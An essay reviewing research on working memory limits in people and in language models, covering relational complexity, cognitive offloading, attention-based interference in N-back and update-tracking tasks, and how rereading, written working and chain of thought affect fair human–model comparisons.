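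*Expert Performance* (Ericsson and Charness, 1994) describes expert skills as ways to "circumvent basic limits on working memory capacity". A person's score on a memory task is therefore not a fixed ceiling, because it depends on what they already know about the material. The limits also matter most when, as Conway et al. put it, the situation does not allow people to use prior knowledge. Many reasoning tests create this situation on purpose by using unfamiliar material, so that nobody can answer from memory.

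### How many variables people can relate

Reasoning also requires people to relate the items they hold in memory. Halford, Wilson and Phillips argued in *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity* (1998) that the complexity of the relations a person can process is a better measure of human limits than the number of items. For example, comparing two numbers is easy, comparing the gaps between two pairs of numbers is harder, and judging whether the result depends on a third factor is harder still.

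Halford and colleagues then looked for the point at which people fail, in *How many variables can humans process* (2005). Their 30 participants were academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science who had experience with this kind of data. Each problem showed a bar chart of made-up results on an everyday topic and a written description with choices to fill in. With two variables, a chart might show that people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and that the preference is stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate cake. Statisticians call this a two-way interaction, and it is a difference between differences:

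(fresh carrot − frozen carrot) − (fresh chocolate − frozen chocolate)

A three-way interaction is the difference between the two-way interactions in two cases, such as cakes with and without icing. Each variable had two values, so the number of bars in the chart doubled with each new variable, from 4 for two variables to 32 for five. Charts with more bars are harder to read whatever the interaction, so Halford and colleagues compared problems with equal numbers of bars, such as one three-way problem and a pair of two-way problems with eight bars in total.

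The researchers made up unfamiliar problems to stop people from chunking. *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of* (2005), a news report on the experiment, explains that a baker thinks of creaming butter, sugar and egg as one step, so doesn't need to track three ingredients.

People were significantly slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones, and on five-way interactions they did no better than chance. Their confidence also fell. In the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information* (2005), Halford quotes one participant as saying of the four-way problems, "Everything fell apart and I had to go back."

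The participants had the chart in front of them, so they had to keep several unfinished comparisons in mind but did not need to memorise the data. This limit is more interesting than digit span because relating several things at once, unlike repeating digits, looks like part of reasoning.

People can't hold five variables in mind at once, but they can break a problem up and write down the parts. A patient student with a pencil can work out a five-way interaction from the heights of the 32 bars with 31 subtractions (16, then 8, 4, 2 and 1), each involving only two numbers. So Halford went too far in saying that people can conceive of at most four dimensions and could not understand a five-dimensional world. Thirty academics reading one kind of chart also provide limited evidence for a general law about the mind, though their failure is more striking because they were experts.

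### Do people with more working memory reason better?

Patrick Kyllonen and Raymond Christal gave working memory and reasoning tests to US Air Force recruits in four studies, with 723, 412, 415 and 594 people. In one of the memory tests, described by Kaufman (2014) in *Working Memory and Fluid Reasoning*, people briefly see three letters, such as H, N, C, followed by the instruction "Add 4". The right answer is L, R, G. Moving one letter four places along the alphabet is easy, but it is hard to remember the other two at the same time.

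In *Reasoning ability is (little more than) working-memory capacity?!* (1990), Kyllonen and Christal estimated the correlation between working memory and reasoning at 0.8 to 0.9. Squaring those figures shows that the two share 64% to 81% of their variance.

Later estimates are lower. In 2005 Phillip Ackerman, Margaret Beier and Mary Boyle pooled many studies and estimated the correlation between working memory and general intelligence at 0.48. Michael Kane, David Hambrick and Andrew Conway replied the same year with a reanalysis of 14 data sets covering more than 3,100 young adults, and estimated the correlation between working memory and reasoning at 0.72. Ackerman's team averaged over a wide mix of tests, while Kane's estimated what several tests of each ability had in common, which gives higher correlations. The two estimates imply shared variance of 23% and 52%, so working memory leaves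 much of the variation in reasoning unexplained. Kaufman adds that the two abilities may be less closely related when people have no time limit.

The correlation between working memory and reasoning does not show that limited working memory causes bad reasoning. If people failed hard puzzles because they ran out of working memory, its correlation with success should be strongest on the puzzles with the most to remember. In 2005, Nash Unsworth and Randall Engle found that operation span, a measure of working memory, correlated about equally with success on a standard test of visual patterns, whatever the memory load of the item. Perhaps people with high spans are better at controlling their attention, which helps on every item.

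### Reasoning with a full memory

Experimenters can better test whether working memory affects reasoning by filling people's working memory on purpose and seeing whether they reason worse. Wim De Neys did this with 308 first-year psychology students in *Dual Processing in Reasoning* (2006).

The students judged whether the conclusions of eight short arguments followed from their premises. In four of them, the logical answer conflicted with common knowledge. For example, one had the premises that all mammals can walk and that whales are mammals, and the conclusion that whales can walk. The conclusion follows, but it is false, so people are tempted to reject it. In the other four, the logical answer was also the believable one. Before each argument, some of the students saw a pattern of dots in a three-by-three grid for 850 milliseconds, which they had to reproduce after answering. One group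 saw three dots in a row, which is easy to remember, another saw four scattered dots, and a third saw no dots.

The dots made no difference when logic and belief agreed, but when the two conflicted, the students did worse as the load rose. With the four-dot pattern, accuracy was 13% lower than without dots among students with high operation spans, 16% lower among those with middle spans and 22% lower among those with low spans. The differences between the three groups were not statistically significant. The students recalled about 89% of the four-dot patterns correctly, so they had not just ignored the dots.

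De Neys considered whether the dots had only made the premises harder to take in, but argued that this should have hurt the other four arguments too. That reply is weak, because a student who barely read the premises could still get those four right from common knowledge. The dots may have disrupted reading, the effort to set belief aside, or both. The distinction hardly matters for someone planning a human baseline, because four dots were enough to lower students' scores on two-line arguments.

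People can sometimes reason well even when their working memory is occupied. Bence Bago and De Neys later gave logical puzzles to hundreds of people in four experiments. The Psychologist reports that people who got the right answer had usually found it by intuition from the start, and less often by correcting a wrong first impression. So a test can seem to require careful reasoning even though many people pass it by intuition.

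### What paper does for people

Outside the laboratory, people seldom do mental tasks entirely in their heads. Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert's *Cognitive Offloading* (2016) reviews research on how people use physical actions to make mental tasks less demanding. Their examples range from setting a phone reminder to tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture.

Chiappe, Vu and Tornquist (2025), in *The role of short-term memory, type of practice and metacognitive judgments*, measured how much writing things down helps on a simple memory task. The 158 students heard letters at one per second and then typed them in order. They could write the letters down as they heard them for the first 30 lists, but not for the next 30.

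| Letters in the list | Accuracy with paper available | Accuracy from memory |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| 6 | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.68 | 0.01 |

Using paper did not raise scores at four letters, but it raised them by 50 points at six and 73 points at eight. Scores as low as 0.01 probably mean that a list counted only if every letter was right. The students always did the memory-only lists last, when they were more tired and rated themselves as less motivated, so the true gains may be a little smaller. Morrison and Richmond ran a similar test on 114 students and varied the order. They compared the lists students chose to write down with those they recalled from memory, and also found no gain at four letters but large gains at six, eight and ten, of 0.7, 1.5 and 1.3 standard deviations.

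Students with paper still got about a third of the ten-letter lists wrong. Many of the letters sound alike (B, C, P, T), and anyone who mishears a letter writes down the wrong one. People also don't always use the paper they have. Chiappe and colleagues found that students wrote down only about 78% of the six-letter lists, even though writing helped a lot at that length. Those who had practised on long lists tended to write down the short ones too, out of habit. Experimenters who want to measure how people perform with notes may have to tell them to take notes.

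Researchers have not settled whether writing things down on paper helps people with poor memories most. Lauren Richmond and colleagues found that it did when everyone had to write, but Morrison and Richmond had earlier found no such pattern when people could choose whether to write.

Having a question on paper also helps people who write nothing down, because they can look back at it. In *Consequences of cognitive offloading* (Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff, 2021), 172 people copied a coloured pattern that they could uncover as often as they liked. When looking again was made harder, people looked less often and copied less well, but they remembered the patterns better in a surprise test afterwards. Someone who must solve a problem after hearing it once is in a similar position, but cannot look back at all.

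Diagrams can help with the reasoning itself. In 1993 Malcolm Bauer and Philip Johnson-Laird gave people pairs of either-or statements about where various people were, and asked what followed. People drew roughly 30% more valid conclusions from diagrams that laid out the alternatives than from sentences, and were about 35 seconds faster. The benefit depends on the diagram, though. Halford's academics had a bar chart that showed every number, but they still had to make the comparisons themselves.

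### Forecasting the human score

A test designer can use these figures to guess where unaided people will fail. The length of a problem matters less than the most a person has to hold in working memory at any one time.

The ordering task that Jiang and Zhai gave to GPT-5.4 is a good case to work through. Suppose someone listens once to a shuffled list of comparisons such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and has to work out the order. If the comparisons came in sequence, the listener would only need to remember who was at the back so far. In a shuffled list they form separate fragments that join up later. Halfway through, the number of separate fragments is on average about a quarter of the number of people in the line:

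| People in the line | Average number of fragments halfway through |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1 |
| 8 | 2 |
| 16 | 4 |
| 1,024 | 256 |

Sixteen people would fill all four of Cowan's chunks, and even that is generous, because three or four unfamiliar names in order are not really one chunk. Unaided listeners would probably start to fail at around eight people, and the longest of these lists has 1,024, more than a hundred times as many. Someone who could reread the list would need to remember only one name at a time, looking up who stands behind Amy, then who stands behind that person, and so on. But the search would be very long, and most people would give up or make a mistake.

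Human scores fall fast once a task exceeds the limit of working memory. In the letter task, accuracy from memory dropped from 92% at four letters to 7% at eight. Such a sudden collapse on longer problems is normal for people and does not mean they have lost the ability to repeat letters. Charts with several variables show a similar decline over a shorter range, from three variables to five. The four-dot load reduces accuracy far less, so a designer who adds a small distraction to a short argument should expect to lose some correct answers but keep most.

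Familiar material raises all of these limits, sometimes enormously, as it did for Faloon. A forecast made for undergraduates will be wrong for chess players looking at chess positions or accountants looking at accounts.

Asking people how they would do is an unreliable way to forecast human scores. Chiappe and colleagues describe an experiment by Risko and Timothy Dunn in which people predicted their own scores on the letter task. They knew longer lists would be harder but still overestimated how much they would remember, especially on the longest lists. A researcher who assumes that anyone could do a test in their head is likely to overestimate human memory in the same way.

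## What limits memory in a language model

Language models make memory mistakes that resemble people's. A person who hears a list once has to recall it from memory and is expected to lose part of it, whereas a model has the whole list in its context window every time it produces a token and should be able to look up any item. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models*, found that models' scores fall as the number of items to track grows, and that their errors are biased towards recent items. Models that did better on these tests also tended to do better on standard benchmarks, much as people with high working memory scores tend to reason better.

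Xiong and colleagues also trained a tiny two-layer network of the same general design on the memory task alone, and it solved the task perfectly. Since the design allows a perfect score, the limit must come from how large models, which learn from ordinary text, use what is in their context window.

### How a model looks back at earlier text

A language model is a stack of layers. In each layer, the model compares the current token with the earlier ones and gives each of them a score. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to one. If s_j is the score of item j, then:

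weight of j = e^(s_j) / (e^(s_1) + e^(s_2) + … + e^(s_n))

In a process called attention, the layer takes a weighted average of the information stored at the earlier positions and adds it to what the model has already computed for the current token. Each layer has several attention heads that do this in parallel, each with its own scores.

A head therefore gets a blend of items instead of just one. In an invented example, a model has to retrieve one letter out of 24, and that letter scores 3 points higher than the other 23, which all tie. The right letter gets 47% of the weight and the others share the rest. With a lead of 5 points, it gets 87%.

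Memory mistakes could come from either of two faults. The model might fail to locate the item because neighbouring items score almost as high and receive some of the attention weight. Or it might locate the item but misread it because other heads and layers have already mixed in information about other items.

### Which rule the model follows

Much of the research on memory in models uses N-back, a test of matching letters N places apart. In 2024 Dongyu Gong, Xingchen Wan and Dingmin Wang found that GPT-3.5's score fell sharply between 1-back and 3-back. They concluded that the model had a working memory capacity of about three, close to a person's.

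In *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, Hu and Lewis (2024) suspected that some models were doing a different task from the one assigned, so they made each model name the letter it was comparing with ("f and e are different"). Qwen 1.5 14B named the right letter every time at 1-back but only 9% of the time at 2-back, because it kept comparing each letter with the one just before. Worked examples did not fix this, and ten short practice rounds with feedback did not get it to two correct answers in a row. If a person did this, an experimenter would conclude that they had misunderstood the instructions. Gemma 2 27B, whose scores were close to GPT-3.5's, started with the right rule but drifted to 1-back about halfway through the list.

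The best model in the study, Llama 3.1 70B, named the right letter 99% of the time at 2-back and 93% at 3-back. After worked examples of every shorter version, it judged 84.75% of letters correctly at 10-back, but always answering "different" would have scored 67%, because only 8 of the 24 letters were matches.

Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision Replace Text in Working Memory?*, found the same substitution in a version of N-back that uses positions on a grid. Two Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion parameters were told to do 2-back or 3-back, but their preferences between the two answers fitted 1-back best. Scores generally improved on larger grids. If the limit were the amount of information, larger grids should have been harder, because they have more positions to tell apart. But on a small grid the marker often returns to a recent square by chance, and these repeats misled the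 models.

### Finding the right letter and misreading it

Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, looked inside 15 models to find out which of the two faults causes the errors. Each list had 24 letters, including four lures, which match the current letter but at the wrong distance, such as three places back in 2-back. The prompt contained three solved lists and the correct answers to all earlier letters in the test list, so a model could not build on its own mistakes. Gong also checked for the substitution that Hu and Lewis had found. Answers fitted the instructed rule best in 76 of 90 cases, and the exceptions were all small models at 4-back or beyond.

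Gong scored the models with d′ ("d-prime"), a standard measure of sensitivity. Plain accuracy flatters anyone who keeps answering "no match", and d′ corrects for this. It uses the share of true matches that the model catches (H) and the share of non-matches that it wrongly calls matches (F):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A model that guesses has a d′ of 0. A model that catches 81% of matches and gives false alarms on 23% of the other letters has a d′ of 0.88 + 0.74, or 1.62. If its false alarm rate falls to 9%, its d′ rises to 2.22.

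The median d′ fell from 2.57 at 1-back to 1.93 at 2-back, 1.40 at 3-back and 0.91 at 4-back. Errors were concentrated on lures, which are letters that match a nearby position but not the one being tested. At 2-back, the median model answered "match" to 79% of lures that were one place off, but to only 4% of other non-matches. People make this error too, and psychologists usually infer that the person remembered the letter but confused its position.

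Gong and Hantao Zhang had earlier attributed the limit to attention in *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models*, after training small networks on N-back. In the new study, Gong identified the heads that mattered most by copying one head's output between two runs that differed in a single letter and measuring how much the answer changed. When the models missed a true match, their main heads were attending elsewhere in a median of 16% of cases at 2-back, 7% at 3-back and 8% at 4-back. In the rest, the heads attended to the right letter, but the model still answered wrongly.

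The largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, is an exception. Its main attention heads attended elsewhere on 68% of its misses at 2-back and 51% at 3-back. Larger models spread the task over more heads, so the five that Gong tracked may not be a good indication of how this one did the task.

On lure errors, the heads usually attended to the lure, which is where a search for the current letter leads. But the models' internal activity contained the information needed to reject it. Gong trained a simple classifier on that activity, and it distinguished true matches from lures almost perfectly. At 2-back, it correctly identified a median of 95% of the lures that the models had mistaken for matches.

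A classifier can find information that a model never uses, so Gong also altered the models and measured the effect. One change sharpened attention by widening the gaps between scores in the three main heads. In the invented example above, this change would raise the correct letter's weight from 47% to 79%. Another change removed half of the information about which letter stood at each earlier position except the correct one.

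| Change to the model | Median change in d′ |
|---|---|
| Sharpen the three main heads | +0.05 |
| Blur every letter except the right one | +0.60 |
| Remove a random part of the activity, same size | −0.03 |
| Blur the right letter instead (2- and 3-back only) | −1.54 |

Blurring the other letters raised d′ in 42 of 43 combinations of model and distance. At 3-back, it raised Qwen2.5-14B's d′ from 1.60 to 3.38, well above the model's unaided 2.42 at 2-back. This method couldn't be used to improve a working model, though, because it requires knowing in advance which letter is the right one.

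Gong concludes that models locate the item but misread it. The evidence is good but not conclusive. Blurring the other letters would help whether models misread the right letter or attend to the wrong one, because a model that attends to the wrong letter also benefits when that letter is blurred. The main evidence that models attend to the right letter is therefore that sharpening attention had so little effect. This evidence is weaker for lures, because sharpening a head that already attends to a lure only makes it attend to the lure more strongly.

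Gong also confirmed that two layers are enough. The score of a network with one attention layer fell from 2.67 at 1-back to 2.15 at 6-back, but a two-layer version scored between 6.4 and 7.2 at every distance. The first layer can fetch the letter from N places back, and the second can then compare it with the current one. The 15 pretrained models have between 6 and 48 layers, which is enough to do N-back well, but their training evidently did not teach them to. The models, which come from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, are also small and old by 2026 standards, with at most 14 billion parameters.

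### Old values that crowd out new ones

Earlier information can disrupt the recall of later information, which psychologists call proactive interference. For example, someone who changes their phone number may keep giving out the old one. *Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) tested this in language models with a long stream of pairs such as "visual art: Pollock" and "tools: plunger". The stream covered 46 categories, each with between 3 and 400 successive values in random order, and the model then had to give the latest value in each category.

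Accuracy fell by roughly the same amount each time the number of updates doubled. By 400 updates, all but one of the mid-sized models had zero accuracy, while the largest did better. Most wrong answers were earlier values from the same category, though at the highest loads the models increasingly gave values that had never appeared.

Longer streams are also longer texts, so Wang and Sun ran a version that kept the length fixed and changed only how many categories the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy was nearly perfect with two categories and below 5% with all 46. Across 30 open models, larger ones resisted interference better, but context window length made no detectable difference. A model may accept a stream of 18,400 pairs and still be unable to tell which value is current, so the context window size a developer reports does not indicate the model's working memory.

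Telling the models partway through to forget all previous updates to a category raised accuracy by less than 10 points at 100 updates, and the errors then clustered just before the instruction. Wang and Sun got better results by inserting a fake exchange in which a user asked for the current values, an assistant gave made-up answers, and the user announced a new list. With this exchange, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well after 150 updates as it normally did after 30 to 45.

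Wang and Sun write that people do well on such tasks and that people's recall levels off as old values pile up, but they base this on earlier psychology experiments and report no human tests of their own. Someone who heard the stream once would fail long before 400 updates, because 46 current values are far more than working memory can hold. Someone with a written copy could read upwards from the bottom until each category appeared. The claim that people would do better is therefore plausible only if they have the written copy.

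The tests ended in May 2025, and newer models have largely solved the simple version. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave models a variable with 256 old values. GPT-4o returned an old value on 32 of 36 prompts, but GPT-5 and Gemini got all 36 right. The newest models still often failed on a harder version, a log of 2,048 operations that moved items among 16 slots. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly reported what a slot held in 9 of 40 cases, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 18 of 40, though nine of Claude's failures came from hitting the limit on output length. Both models got all 40 right when given a snapshot of the final state instead of the log. Following 2,048 moves also takes many steps, so these failures may not be purely failures of memory.

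Guo and colleagues looked for the cause in smaller open models. As in Gong's study, a classifier could usually read the correct value from the model's internal activity even when the answer was wrong. But here attention was part of the problem. When Qwen2.5-7B failed, the share of its attention on old values was 19 percentage points higher than when it succeeded. Old values can receive most of the attention simply because there are more of them. If one current value and nine old ones all get the same score, the current one receives only 10% of the weight.

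Guo and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 16% to 95% by shifting its attention towards the current value, which corrected 678 of the 711 errors in which it had picked an old value. A cruder version of the method corrected only 13 of 491 errors in Qwen2.5-14B. These results don't contradict Gong's, because Guo and colleagues had to tell the method which value was current, whereas Gong only sharpened the existing attention. Together they suggest that picking a lure and picking an old value can have different causes and need different repairs, even though the errors look alike.

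Models may also differ from people in whether they tend to forget earlier or later items. In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) found that, in all 39 models, earlier items interfered with memory of later ones more than later items interfered with memory of earlier ones. People memorising pairs usually show the opposite pattern. The order in which a test presents information could therefore favour either side. More than 97% of the models' wrong answers showed no sign of uncertainty, so a reader could not tell from the answer that the model had mixed up two values.

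### Giving a model a human-sized store

If models and people run out of memory for different reasons, a researcher might try to impose the human limit on the model. Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* because they wanted simulated users who forget as real users do, for example to train AI tutors. They gave ten memory tests to 50 people and nine models.

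Without any such limit, the models mostly did far better than people. All nine recalled 20 digits in order, while people averaged 6.88. On 1-, 2- and 3-back combined, Claude Opus 4.6 got 97.6% right, GPT-5.4 got 93.1% and people got 86.6%. The steep decline that Gong found in small models therefore does not carry over to the strongest models on this easier test. Qwen3-30B Instruct scored zero on N-back. Guessing between two answers would have scored far higher, so the instructions or the answer format probably caused the zero.

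Results for reversed lists are less consistent. *Backward Digit Span Benchmarks Working Memory in LLMs* reports that 15 frontier models repeated digits in order almost perfectly but did far worse when they had to reverse them. In the study by Wang and colleagues, GPT-5.4 reversed 20 digits without trouble, while Llama 3 8B could reverse only about nine. The age of the models or the length of the lists may explain the difference.

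Wang and colleagues tried three ways of making the models more human. They first told each model that it was simulating a person in a psychology experiment, then also reminded it that people have limited memory and make mistakes. Finally, they gave the model a store with four entries, following Cowan's estimate of human capacity. The model read the material, selected what to store, and then answered in a fresh run that contained only the store and the question. The table gives the longest list of digits that each of five models could repeat. The human average was 6.88.

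| Model | Told to simulate a person | Also reminded of limits | Four-entry store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.00 | 20.00 | 20.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.00 | 20.00 | 19.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20.00 | 20.00 | 7.00 |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 19.84 | 4.34 | 9.00 |
| Llama 3 8B | 20.00 | 20.00 | 0.00 |

Telling models to act like a person did not change the digit span of most of them, though it pushed one below the human average. The store had a large effect, but it varied from none to a complete loss of the list.

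Claude Opus 4.6 could keep all 20 digits because the store limited the number of entries but not their size. The prompt specified one to three items per entry, which would allow at most 12 digits in four entries, so the model must have packed in more. Steve Faloon similarly grouped digits into running times. A four-chunk limit restricts memory little unless the size of each chunk is also limited.

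On N-back, the store even raised some scores. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 97.6% to 98.8%, GPT-5.4 from 93.1% to 95.1%, and Llama 3.3 70B from 31.5% to 87.4%. Four entries are enough for 3-back, which needs only the last three letters. The store may also have helped by removing older letters that would otherwise interfere, which would fit Gong's explanation.

Even when the models' scores became more human, their errors did not. When people got a list of digits wrong, their answer had the right number of digits 55% of the time, compared with 87% for models with the reminder, which typically repeated the whole list with one or two wrong digits in the middle. Models with the store tended to drop the end of the list. Showing GPT-5.4 the complete answers of five real participants made its scores on that test more human, but showing it answers from a different memory test did not help.

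### Matching the load on memory

Twenty varied digits are far more than most people can hold in memory, but any of these nine models can handle them easily. A handful of variables that keep changing may be harder for a model than for a person who can cross out old values. Giving both sides the same number of items therefore doesn't remove the effect of memory from a comparison of reasoning. It would be better to measure how each side's score changes as items are added and as they become more alike, and then compare reasoning where neither side is close to its limit.

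Researchers should also score lures separately. Suppose a person and a model both get 70% on 3-back. If the model's errors are nearly all on lures and the person's are spread over the whole list, the model is confusing similar items while the person is losing track in general. Removing the lures would help the model much more than the person.

Anyone who gives a model a human-sized memory store needs to check on more than one task that it produces human-sized limits. With the four-entry store, Llama 3.3 70B had a digit span of 7, almost exactly the human average. With the same store, it scored 4.9 out of 10 on questions about a passage it had just read, while people scored 7.1.

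## Removing rereading and written working

In most comparisons between people and models, the two sides differ in something simpler than a four-entry memory store, such as whether they can reread the question or write anything down before answering. These differences can be enough to determine which side does better.

### Looking back at the question

Dentella, Günther and colleagues (2023), in *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*, gave seven chatbots 40 short puzzles about who did what to whom. For example, given "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary", the chatbots had to say whether Mary deceived Lucy. To keep the language simple, the researchers used common verbs, no pronouns and three or five named people per puzzle. Each model answered every puzzle three times at any length and three times in one word. As a group the models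 did no better than guessing, and the best, GPT-4, got 83% right. Four hundred people each answered half the puzzles and got about 90% right. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models lack a real understanding of language.

The people had the statement and the question on the same screen. In *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans*, Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues (2025) suspected that this explained much of their success. They gave the same puzzles to 120 new people, who answered in one word. Half saw the statement and question on one page, while the other half read the statement first and could not go back to it after moving on to the question.

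| Who answered | Correct |
|---|---|
| o1, a reasoning model from OpenAI | 100% |
| People who could look back | 85.2% |
| GPT-4 | 81% |
| Falcon-180B | 76% |
| People who could not look back | 73.0% |

People scored 12 points lower when they could not reread. GPT-4 scored 4 points below the people who could reread and 8 points above those who could not. The published version, *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements* (Rakshit, Hu and colleagues, 2026), lists the reasoning model as o1-mini and adds GPT-5, which also got everything right.

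Rakshit and colleagues report both human scores, but think the lower one is the right comparison. Listeners can't replay speech, they argue, and readers mostly go back only when they have failed to understand. Someone who scans a text for the answer is solving a problem, which is different from ordinary comprehension. They also note that some language models' predictions track how long people spend on each word when reading without looking back.

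The people who could look back seem the closer match to a model, which has the whole statement in its context window when it answers, as Rakshit and colleagues accept. The link with reading times shows that people slow down at words a model predicts poorly, but it doesn't show that the model has a listener's memory. The dispute was also about meaning, and few would say that a reader who understood a sentence about five people and then forgot which of them did the kissing had failed to understand English. The harder condition makes more sense if the question is whether models process language the way listeners do, because memory is part of how listeners process it.

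If people may reread, Dentella's ranking still holds narrowly for the models in the original study. GPT-4's score comes from 120 one-word replies, so its 4-point deficit is about five answers. GPT-5 and o1-mini beat both the people who could reread and those who couldn't. Rereading therefore affects the comparison with the chatbots of 2023, but allowing it doesn't support a general claim that language models fail at such sentences.

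Even the better match is imperfect, because models and people look back differently. A person can reread the statement with the question in mind, but a model stores information about each word before it reaches the question and doesn't revise it afterwards. The model is like someone who took detailed notes before hearing the question and can now consult only those notes. Researchers could reduce this difference by putting the question first for both people and models, or by repeating the statement after the question so that the model processes it again.

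### Other disputes over the same puzzles

Even people who could look back scored only 85% in the new study, against 90% in the old one. Rakshit and colleagues attribute the gap to two very easy attention checks, which they believe Dentella's team counted in the human score. Dentella and colleagues write that they left the checks out, which fits their total of 24,000 human replies, exactly 60 puzzle replies from each of 400 people. Even if the checks had made up 5% of the trials and everyone had passed them, counting them would have raised the score only from 85.2% to 85.9%. Repetition may explain part of the gap, since Dentella's participants answered each puzzle three times and the new participants answered once.

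Memory doesn't explain all the human mistakes either. In another puzzle, Steve hugs Molly, Molly kisses Donna, and the reader is asked whether anyone kissed Molly. The expected answer is no, but a reader may reasonably assume that Donna kissed Molly back. Two-fifths of the puzzles ask about kissing, hugging or greeting. People in both studies made more errors on these, as did the two weakest models, Bard and Gemini.

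The models in Dentella's study did worse when they could write as much as they liked than when they had to use one word. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, which makes it weaker evidence against written working than it seems. Rakshit and colleagues had 350 people judge the 840 longer answers again. On 245 answers, at least 80% of the judges disagreed with the original mark. They judged 191 answers right that had been marked wrong, and 54 wrong that had been marked right. Together, these changes raise the models' average by 16 points.

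The order of the writing matters too. When Gemini had to work out whether John had read to Franck, it first said that this was "impossible to say for sure" and then gave a long list of reasons. A model produces its text from left to right, so only the steps it writes before its answer can help it the way a student's notes help the student.

Dentella's group has not changed its view. In *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT* (2025), Murphy, Leivada and colleagues tested o3-mini at high reasoning effort, so the model wrote out steps before answering. It accepted "Fewer athletes have been to Beijing than I have", which sounds fine but makes no sense as a comparison. Goldberg and colleagues had asked their 120 participants to rate a similar sentence, "More people have been to Russia than I have", and the average rating was 4.85, where 7 means completely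 grammatical. The model may be missing a rule of English, but many people seem to miss it too.

### Answering in a single pass

A model that must answer immediately does a fixed amount of computation for each token, because the text passes once through the same number of layers however hard the problem is. In that respect, it resembles a person who must answer right away without paper.

Suppose a ball is under one of five cups and someone reads out a list of swaps. The obvious method takes one step per swap, because each swap changes what the next one does to the ball. If a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is true, no model of the usual design can find the ball in one pass, without written working, for lists of every length. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2024 that written steps remove this limit if there are enough of them. A model gains little if the number of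 steps grows only very slowly with the length of the problem, but it can track the ball with about one step per swap. If the number may grow as any polynomial in the problem's length, a model can in principle solve everything an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

The proof concerns lists that grow without limit, so it doesn't predict where a particular model will fail. A model with many layers could still handle every list in a given test. The proof also doesn't explain why models struggle to multiply in one pass, because circuits of a fixed depth can multiply numbers of any length if they are wide enough.

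Not allowing a model a chain of thought is, in one respect, stricter than not allowing a person paper. A person without paper can still think for a minute, muttering "carry the one" along the way. Once a model has passed the text through its layers, it can compute further only by producing another token. Imposing the same limit on people would mean stopping them from pausing to think as well as taking away their paper.

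On the other hand, a large model can do far more in one pass than a person can in a snap judgment. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested models on 43 sets of questions without allowing chain of thought ("CoT"). Its paper *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5.5 correctly answers about half the questions that take people roughly three minutes. That length of time has doubled about once a year since 2019. People answering at once would be a very weak baseline for such a model, and giving them three minutes without paper would make it a better one.

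Written steps do not always help models. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) found in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* that accuracy on mathematics problems rose with the length of the reasoning up to a point and then fell. DeepSeek-R1 also tended to return to ideas it had already tried. It wrote longer chains of thought for sentences that people find hard to read, which looks very human, but it also reasoned in circles on simple control sentences.

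### Reading scrambled code

Programmers sometimes scramble their code so that rivals can't copy it. They replace helpful names with meaningless or misleading ones and break up the order in which the steps run, without changing what the program does. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, tested how well 50 computer science undergraduates could follow such code. Each student had 75 minutes to work out what each of 12 short functions would output for a given input. They could not run the code, but they had a pencil and blank paper.

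The students got 40.5% right on the original code and 31.1% on the most heavily scrambled version. Accuracy fell from 43.3% to 15.9% on JavaScript but rose from 37.5% to 48.2% on Python. Each of these four figures comes from only about 60 answers, so the rise may be partly noise.

One function built a sequence in which each number is the sum of the previous three, and the students had to find the value at position 14, which is 927. Only one of 12 answers was right on the versions that kept the original order of steps. The usual wrong answers were small numbers such as 3, 12 or 15. Nguyen and colleagues describe the task as too much for working memory, but the students didn't need to rely on it, because the problem takes twelve short additions on paper. It seems more likely that most of them never started adding. The students with the letter lists also showed that people don't always take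 the notes they could, so a baseline "with paper" may partly measure how willing people are to write out their working.

The same research group later gave these functions to seven small language models. The best model in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* had 7 billion parameters and had learned to reason from the outputs of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. It got 63.8% right on the original code and 56.2% on the most scrambled version. These figures appear to be averages over 21 kinds of prompt, some of which restricted the model's writing, so it probably scored higher when it could use a chain of thought freely.

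Under a tight token limit, which went as low as 50, the strongest models' odds of a right answer were 12.5 times lower. A model that had been getting 64% right would then get about 12% right. A drop this large is not surprising, because correct answers on a related set of functions averaged more than 900 tokens, and 50 tokens leave room for only a few lines of working.

Llama-3.1-8B, which is not a reasoning model, scored higher when prompted to write out its working. On the original code it got 5% right when asked only for the output, and 40% when the prompt asked it to simulate the program line by line and included a worked example. The higher score is level with the students', but it is based on 20 functions, and the example may have helped as much as the instruction.

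The fair comparison here is between students with paper and models with a chain of thought, and the best small model outperforms the students. Comparing the capped model with the same students would not show that machine reasoning is more fragile, because the students were never tested without paper and how much their performance would drop is unknown.

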